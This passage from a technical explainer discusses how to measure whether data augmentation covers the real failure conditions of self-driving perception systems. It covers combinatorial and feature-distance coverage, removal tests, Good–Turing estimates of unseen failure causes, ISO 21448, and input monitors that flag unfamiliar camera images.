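At any one angle, the network did much worse on uncovered images than on covered ones, so the measure is useful for identifying hard cases. It is much less useful for predicting a model's accuracy in new conditions. The share of test pairs missing from training was 7% at both 15° and 60°, but accuracy was 95% at 15° and 27% at 60°. At 90°, more than two thirds of the images counted as covered, and the network got 79% of those wrong.

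The reverse measure, the share of training pairs missing from the test data, did rise steadily as accuracy fell. In practice, though, it could give false warnings. A car that drives only on motorways never meets most of the pairs in its training data, which raises the measure even if every pair it does meet was in that data.

In *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics to Anticipate Classification*, Cody and Freeman (2023) applied the reverse measure to six small datasets, such as measurements of wine and rice. They compared its values for correctly and incorrectly classified examples and took a large gap as a sign that coverage predicts errors. Describing the data with learned features widened the gap in 10 of 18 comparisons but narrowed it in all three rice comparisons.

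Group size may explain part of the gap. A classifier that is right 90% of the time has nine times as many correct examples as incorrect ones, and the larger group will contain more of the training combinations. The gap was near zero only for a classifier with 48% accuracy, whose two groups are almost equal in size.

A single occurrence may also be too little for a model to learn from. Lanus, Lee and colleagues (2025) point out that one test is enough to reveal a fault in most ordinary software, but a learning model needs repeated examples. In their pilot study, uneven frequencies sometimes raised performance and sometimes lowered it, and adding more data did not always correct the effect. The pneumonia model that recognised the hospital was trained on patients with and without pneumonia from both hospitals, so coverage of those pairs was 100% even though disease rates at the two hospitals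 were very different.

In 2024 slides, Kuhn acknowledges that the link between set differences and accuracy needs much more work. NIST's *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement* (2016), a project page last updated in June 2026, still describes methods for measuring the input space as under development. For now, a missing combination is a good reason to collect or generate examples of it, but a high coverage percentage is not evidence that a model's error is low.

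### Distance in a feature space

Two pictures labelled "night, rain" can look very different, and a list of factors can't show this. Distance measures compare the images through their features, as the Minimal Sample Distance does for transformations. Write φ(x) for the features that a neural network gives image x. Given n real failure images x_i and a set of generated images g_j, the share of failures with a generated image nearby is

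F_r = (1/n) · #{ i : min_j ‖φ(x_i) − φ(g_j)‖ ≤ r }

The symbol # means "the number of", and r is the largest distance that counts as near.

The share of failures covered depends heavily on r, so it means very little without reference points. Suppose a developer has 100 real images of glare in which a detector failed (the numbers are invented). The developer sets r so that 80 of them have another real glare image, from a different drive, within that distance. Ordinary training images fall within r of 20 failures, and artificially brightened images fall within r of 55. The augmentation has closed 35 of the 60 percentage points between ordinary training images and real glare. The number of generated images must also stay fixed in such comparisons, because adding more can raise the share but never lower it.

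Ready-made tools measure something slightly different. *Coverage*, from the documentation for the dataset-checking library DataEval, describes a measure that finds images with too few similar images in the same dataset, such as a rare cow on a beach. By default, it looks for 20 neighbours within a radius of each image. In adaptive mode, DataEval chooses that radius so that a set share of images, 1% by default, counts as uncovered. This helps find the most isolated images, but the share shows nothing about the dataset because the user chose it.

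#### The choice of network

The measure can only detect differences that appear in the features. If the network that produces them barely responds to brightness, a glare image gets almost the same features as a clear image of the same street, and the failure counts as covered even without augmentation. If the network instead reacts strongly to the texture of computer graphics, all generated images seem far from real ones, including useful ones.

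Mintun and colleagues got similar results when they computed their Minimal Sample Distance with a different kind of network. But they suspect that their features represent brightness poorly, which would explain why the distance predicted error only weakly for brightness changes. In the digit experiment, Cody and colleagues found no correlation between coverage and error once they left out the learned factor. A developer should therefore try at least two networks and check that each gives known failures different features from known successes.

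#### Affinity and diversity

Other measures rate an augmentation by its effect on a model. Gontijo-Lopes, Cubuk and colleagues (2020), in *Affinity and Diversity*, define affinity for a model m trained on ordinary images:

affinity = accuracy of m on augmented validation images − accuracy of m on the originals

If the model gets 90% of the originals right and 72% of the augmented versions, the affinity is −18 points. A value near zero means the existing model finds the augmented images about as easy as the originals. Diversity is the final training loss of a model trained with the augmentation, on the reasoning that varied data is harder to fit.

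They measured affinity and diversity for 204 augmentations of small images and 223 of larger photographs. Neither measure alone predicted which augmentations would help, but the two together predicted this much better. At a given diversity, augmentations with higher affinity gave better accuracy, and at a given affinity, more diversity generally helped. Augmentations with low affinity can still help. For example, rotating half of the small images by 45° had an affinity below −15 points but raised test accuracy by more than 2 points.

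*DivAug* (2021) plotted several methods and found that the two goals partly conflict. *A Comprehensive Survey on Data Augmentation* (2024) defines affinity differently, as a ratio of the two accuracies, so the −18 points in the example would become 0.80.

These measures have two drawbacks here. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues scored accuracy on ordinary test images, so an augmentation that does well on both measures could still be useless in real fog. Calculating diversity also requires training a model with the augmentation, and the developer could then just test that model on real images.

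#### Scores for a whole synthetic dataset

Song and colleagues also propose an overall score for synthetic data. They train one detector on the synthetic data and another on each real dataset, then test every detector on every dataset. Let P_oi be the score of the synthetic-trained detector on real dataset i, and P_oo its score on synthetic test images. Their measure of simulation quality is a weighted average of the ratios:

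A = Σ w_i · P_oi / P_oo

The weight w_i is larger when a detector trained on real dataset i keeps more of its score on the synthetic images. The published scores for Virtual KITTI give ratios of 0.66 for KITTI and 0.39 for BDD100K, and an A of about 0.49.

Virtual KITTI copies streets from KITTI, yet BDD100K gets 62% of the weight. The detector trained on BDD100K scored higher on the virtual streets (0.885) than on its own test images (0.712). The formula counts this as a sign of similarity, but the score is probably higher because the virtual images are easier.

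The ratio A can also rise when the detector does no better on any real image. If the synthetic test images became harder and P_oo fell from 0.94 to 0.70, for example, A would rise by a third.

### Removal tests

Combination and distance measures can show that the training data contains a certain combination, or an image close to a real failure, but not that the model learned anything useful from it. A removal test checks this by training the model with and without a transformation while keeping everything else the same. The result is the relative robustness τ defined earlier, expressed as a fall in error on real examples of one condition. The stain and lane-detection results count as demonstrated because they come from such comparisons. Incident-weighted coverage also depends on such comparisons when it counts six incidents as demonstrated.

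The developer can add T to a plain recipe or remove it from a full one, and the results may differ because transformations can substitute for each other. In this invented example, error on real fog barely changes when the developer removes one transformation:

| Training recipe | Error on real fog |
|---|---|
| All 12 transformations | 20% |
| Without the fog formula | 21% |
| Without contrast changes | 21% |
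| Without either | 28% |

Someone who removed only one at a time would conclude that neither matters much. Together they reduce error by 8 points.

#### What they cost

Training results vary from run to run, so each recipe needs several runs. With 12 transformations and five runs per recipe, removing one at a time takes 65 runs, including five with the full set. Removing every pair as well takes another 330. Testing all 4,096 possible subsets would take 20,480 runs, which is feasible only for small models. A company with a large model could instead remove related transformations as a group, such as all the weather effects, and then examine only the groups that matter. Mintun and colleagues ran an experiment with 512 subsets, but it doesn't establish coverage of any real condition because its test distortions were artificial.

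Switching a transformation off late in training takes less compute than training a model without it, but doesn't show how the model would have performed if it had never seen the transformation, because the model still benefits from what it learned earlier. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues found that some augmentations lowered accuracy when used throughout training but raised it above the unaugmented baseline when switched off partway.

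Collecting and labelling real examples can cost more than the computing. Suppose two detectors, one trained with artificial fog and one without, look for the same 500 pedestrians in real fog. Of the 40 pedestrians that only one detector finds, the one trained with fog finds 26 and the other finds 14, a gain of 2.4 percentage points. If the two were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 8% of the time, so 500 labelled pedestrians are not enough to confirm a gain of this size. Collecting that many in dust or on a rare road layout could take years.

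A related experiment removes combinations of conditions from the training data and leaves the augmentations unchanged. *Combinatorial Testing Applications for Artificial Intelligence Metacognition* (Lanus and Freeman, 2025) describes this experiment on satellite images of aircraft. For each combination, the researchers train a new model on a training set without it, then compare the model's results on test images with and without that combination. Training set size and all other settings stay the same.

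*Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Lanus, Lee and Freeman, 2024) reports that landscape type, hour of day and image resolution affected both missed aircraft and false detections. Season affected only missed aircraft, and the steepest viewing angle affected neither. The p-value for landscape was below 0.001 on both measures, so chance is an unlikely explanation. For season it was 0.04, which is weak evidence given that the study made ten such comparisons. Developers can use results like these to decide which factors to include in a combination measure and where a removal test on augmentations is worth running.

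The result of a removal test applies only to the model and training set tested. The benefit of an augmentation can shrink as developers add real data, which happened with generated fog in lane detection, so they should repeat the test after major changes to either the model or the training set.

### What a coverage claim should report

A single percentage is not enough to judge a claim, because the same 40 incidents can yield anything from 12.5% to 67%. The entries on the right are invented and continue the earlier examples.

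| Minimum to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Where the list comes from | 40 crash reports from one year, after removing duplicates |
| How certain the causes are | 10 "cannot tell", 9 non-shift causes; two coders with a kappa of 0.66 |
| The transformations and their settings | 12, including formula fog with visibility from 50 to 300 m |
| Nominal coverage, with its range | 14 of 40 (35%), or 60% if every "cannot tell" incident matched |
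| Demonstrated coverage | 6 of 40 (15%), with the test behind each one |
| Error on real examples with and without the augmentation | Real fog: 20% with the fog formula and contrast changes, 28% without either; five runs each, 500 pedestrians |
| Losses in other conditions | Real night scenes: error rose from 17% to 18% |
| Conditions without a real-data test | Glare and airborne dust |

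## Estimating the failures that are not yet on any list

A developer could cover every cause on a list of failures and still face a large risk, because the list contains only failures that have happened and been reported. For example, a list drawn up in July 2025 could not have included the school-bus fault that Waymo introduced a month later. Developers can use statistics to estimate roughly how much the list misses, and a monitor in the car can detect some unfamiliar conditions as they arise.

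### Known and unknown scenarios in ISO 21448

*Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO 21448, 2022), a standard from the International Organization for Standardization, deals with this problem. It covers hazards that arise in road vehicles without any fault. Their causes include poor perception, a lack of robustness to changes in sensor input, and unexpected decisions by the software. The standard therefore applies both to Teslas that lose track of a car in glare and to a Waymo that detects flood water and drives on.

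The standard divides scenarios in two ways, which gives four classes. The examples are invented.

| | Known | Unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Not hazardous | Light rain, which the car handled well in tests | An untested junction that the car would handle well |
| Hazardous | Dense fog, in which the car missed pedestrians in tests | An untested junction where the car would fail to give way |

Augmentation based on a list of past failures addresses known hazardous scenarios. It may also help with some unknown ones, but nobody can check this scenario by scenario. According to *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023), the SOTIF standard's criterion is whether the chance of meeting an unknown hazardous scenario is "sufficiently small". The standard sets no numerical threshold but suggests 16 methods for evaluating the remaining risk.

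*Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) points out that the risk from a class of scenarios depends on how often they occur and how much harm they do, as well as how many there are. Conditions can also coincide more often than they would if they were independent. If low sun affects 5% of driving and stationary queues affect 2%, multiplying gives 0.1% for both together, but the true figure may be higher because rush hour can coincide with sunset in winter.

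The 2022 edition is still in force, and ISO began work on a draft of the second edition in July 2026. Its companion for machine learning, ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), is a specification with less formal standing than a full standard. It describes properties of AI systems that a manufacturer can use to argue that a vehicle is safe. ISO decided in February 2026 to revise it, and in October registered projects for two full standards on the subject, *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* on definitions and *Part 2* on general requirements.

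### The chance that the next cause is new

Good–Turing estimation, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, uses the causes that have appeared only once. If f₁ causes appear exactly once among n incidents, the chance that the next incident has a new cause is about

f₁ / n

If 10 causes appear only once each in the earlier list of 40 incidents, the estimated chance that the next incident has a cause not on the list is 10/40, or 25%. This is because, if each incident is removed in turn, its cause is missing from the other 39 in 10 of the 40 cases, and the next incident is in nearly the same position as the one removed. So even if augmentation fixed every cause on the list, about one in four of the incidents that would have happened without it could still happen.

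An estimate from 40 incidents is rough. If five other causes appear twice each, a standard approximation gives a 95% range of about 5% to 45%. The calculation also requires a known cause for every incident. In the earlier example, 10 incidents were marked "cannot tell". If 10 causes appeared once each among the remaining 30 incidents, the estimate would be 33%.

The 25% is a share of incidents, not a risk per trip. If the 40 incidents occurred over 2 million trips, dividing the 10 causes seen only once by the number of trips gives an estimated rate of about 5 incidents with a new cause per million trips.

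The result also depends on how finely the coders divide the causes, so they should fix their categories before they count. If they code every incident as "perception error", no cause appears exactly once and the estimate is zero. If they treat every combination of street, weather and vehicle as a separate cause, all 40 incidents have causes that appear exactly once and the estimate is 100%. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) demonstrate the effect in *Blind-Spot Mass* with recordings from wearable motion sensors. Adding the sensor's tilt and the intensity of movement to the type of activity increased the number of observed states from 14 to 78 and raised the estimated share of use in states with little data. With an even finer division, they estimated that about 95% of use falls in states with fewer than five examples. This is not an error rate, because a model may still handle many of those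 states correctly.

A related formula, the Good–Toulmin estimator, predicts how many new causes will turn up in a further batch of incidents. *Rarity of Singletons Matters & Supplementary Materials* (2026) notes that it works well for a batch up to the size of the original sample but can become unstable beyond that. Let f_k be the number of causes that appear k times, and t the size of the new batch divided by the old. The estimate is

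f₁t − f₂t² + f₃t³ − …

Suppose the 40 incidents consist of 10 causes seen once, five seen twice, two seen three times, one seen four times and one seen ten times. For the next 40 incidents (t = 1), the formula gives 5 new causes. For the next 80 (t = 2), it gives −1,024, which is meaningless.

### Why the draws have to be independent and the process stable

Good–Turing estimation assumes that incidents are independent draws from a process that stays the same. Seven Waymo cars drove into the same kind of lane closure on one day in May 2026, and those incidents are hardly independent. If the list of 40 included such a group, and no other incident had that cause, counting the group as one incident would leave 34 incidents and 11 causes that appear only once, raising the estimate from 25% to 32%.

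A software update changes the process by removing some causes of failure and adding others. Expanding to a new city also changes it, by adding local causes that the old record doesn't contain. Because reporting is selective, the estimate applies only to the next *reported* incident, and causes that rarely lead to a report may be missing from both the list and the estimate.

Tests don't have to match real use if testers know how the two differ. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) calculates an upper bound on the chance that the next use of a system produces a new kind of failure. It weights each new failure by how common its conditions are in real use compared with the tests. If fog makes up 2% of real driving but 20% of test drives, a new failure found in fog counts as a tenth of a failure. But if the chance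 of a new failure could change arbitrarily from one test to the next, past tests would provide no information about it. A developer who updates the software can't simply reuse the old bound.

Their bound also lets developers check the result after every test and stop once it is low enough, whereas an ordinary Good–Turing bound is valid only for a number of tests fixed in advance. In an experiment with records of AI coding agents, the procedure needed 3,045 sessions on average to bring the bound below 10%. That is a lot of testing for a bound that would still be much too high for a safety-critical system.

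### What a clean test run shows

Suppose a detector makes no mistakes in 1,000 independent scenes of real fog. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^1000. Setting that chance to 5% gives a 95% upper confidence bound on p of about 0.3%. For n scenes without a failure, the bound is roughly 3/n, so statisticians call this the rule of three.

A failure rate of 0.3% is not necessarily low. For a fleet that meets 100,000 foggy scenes a year, the test result is consistent with up to 300 failures a year.

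The scenes must also be independent. If the 1,000 scenes come from only 20 drives, and scenes within a drive are nearly identical, the test is closer to 20 scenes, and the bound would be about 14%. If the detector fails once and the developer fixes the problem, a clean result on the same scenes doesn't restore the 0.3% bound, because the developer has adjusted the detector to those scenes.

The bound holds only for fog like that in the sample. A thousand daytime scenes with 150 m visibility provide no bound for fog at night or for 50 m visibility. Likewise, a test on artificial fog with no failures gives a bound only for artificial fog.

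ISO 21448 gives a similar target as an example, which is no hazardous behaviour during an endurance run of a set length. To support a claim of fewer than one hazardous event per 100,000 hours, a manufacturer would need about 300,000 hours without one.

### How much driving data is enough?

*Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues, 2025) applies the same arithmetic to driving scenarios taken from drone recordings of German motorways. Each scenario records the positions and speeds of a vehicle and up to eight neighbours over three seconds. A neural network sorted 9,841 training scenarios into categories. The team then added an imaginary unseen category with a chosen frequency and simulated how many scenarios one would have to collect to be 95% certain of seeing every category at least once.

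For an imaginary category that makes up one scenario in 1,000, earlier work with 15 artificial categories had found a requirement of 2,991 scenarios. This is almost exactly the 3,000 that the rule of three gives. With categories from real traffic, the requirement depended on how many there were:

| Categories found in the recordings | Scenarios needed |
|---|---|
| 64 | 3,853 |
| 128 | 29,986 |
| 253 | 35,773 |

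The 9,841 scenarios are therefore enough with 64 categories but not with 128, probably because a finer division creates categories rarer than the imaginary one, and the simulation has to run until those appear too. These figures are approximate, since the team ran far fewer simulations than its precision target required.

Even a collection that passes this test can miss many rare categories. Suppose 1,000 unknown categories each make up one scenario in 10,000, together accounting for 10% of driving. A collection of 3,000 scenarios would miss about 74% of them, or 7.4% of all driving. The test for a category with a frequency of one in 1,000 wouldn't reveal this, because it applies to one category at a time. Good–Turing is a better measure because it estimates the combined frequency of all unseen categories.

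*Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) concludes that finding enough hazards before release may cost too much if they are spread over very many rare conditions. Categories based on positions and speeds would also leave out glare or a police officer's hand signal, however many scenarios the developer collects.

### Flagging unfamiliar input during use

Testing can't find every failure, so a car can also check each camera image while driving and flag those that look unlike its training data. This doesn't require a list of conditions in advance. The car could then slow down, hand over to the driver or save the image for the developers.

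*Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving* (Keser, Orhan and colleagues, 2025) compared four families of vision foundation models, which are large networks trained on broad collections of images. Each network turned the Cityscapes training images of German streets into lists of features. The researchers used five methods to measure how close a new image's features were to the training features. When testing ACDC's bad-weather images, they added clear-weather ACDC images to the familiar set to help isolate the effect of the weather.

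The table gives results for one of the best combinations, which pairs Grounding DINO's image network with a model of the density of the training features. The threshold accepts 95% of familiar images, so the false-alarm rate is 5% throughout.

| Unfamiliar images | Real or artificial | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Objects lying on the road | Real | 84% |
| Objects inserted into street scenes | Artificial | 98% |
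| Light fog | Artificial | 64% |
| Dense fog | Artificial | 100% |
| Lens flare | Artificial | 95% |
| Rain, with drops on the lens | Artificial | 100% |
| Fog | Real | 92% |
| Night | Real | 98% |
| Rain | Real | 65% |
| Snow | Real | 96% |
| Indian roads | Real | 100% |

These results are strong but may be somewhat optimistic, because the team selected the combination for its performance on these same tests. Methods that relied on the driving model's own outputs did much worse. One that measured the model's uncertainty missed 88% of the images with real objects on the road.

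Tests of monitors on artificial images can also be misleading. The monitor flagged every image with artificial rain but missed about a third of those with real rain. The researchers attribute this to drops on the lens, which appear in the artificial images but not in the real ones. The benchmark has no separate test of real glare or airborne dust.

A 5% false-alarm rate is also high for a car that checks images continuously. At one image per second, it means 180 false alarms an hour. If one image in 100 shows an unfamiliar object and the monitor catches 84% of those, only about one alarm in seven is correct. Requiring several alarms in a row before warning the driver or system would reduce false warnings but delay real ones.

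### Failures that look familiar

A model can get familiar-looking images wrong and unfamiliar ones right. Keser and colleagues tested this with a segmentation model trained on Cityscapes, which scored 43.6 out of 100 on images of Indian roads. It scored 49.4 on the quarter of those images that the monitor rated most familiar, so discarding the other three quarters removed only a small part of the error.

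Pal and colleagues describe a related gap, in which a condition is part of normal use but has few training examples. A monitor may accept it because it resembles common conditions, even though the model has had little chance to learn the right response.

Augmentation could widen this gap. If a developer trains the monitor on the same augmented images as the driving model, the monitor learns to treat artificial fog as familiar. It may then raise no alarm in real fog, even if the driving model still can't detect pedestrians there. Training the monitor only on real images would avoid this, but it would also cause more alarms in fog that the driving model can handle.

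An input monitor would also miss a wrong decision about an ordinary scene. A school bus with its lights flashing may look much like the buses in the training data, and the monitor has no access to the rule that makes the car move off. To find such failures, developers have to check what the car did, for example by reviewing every time it passed a stopped school bus.
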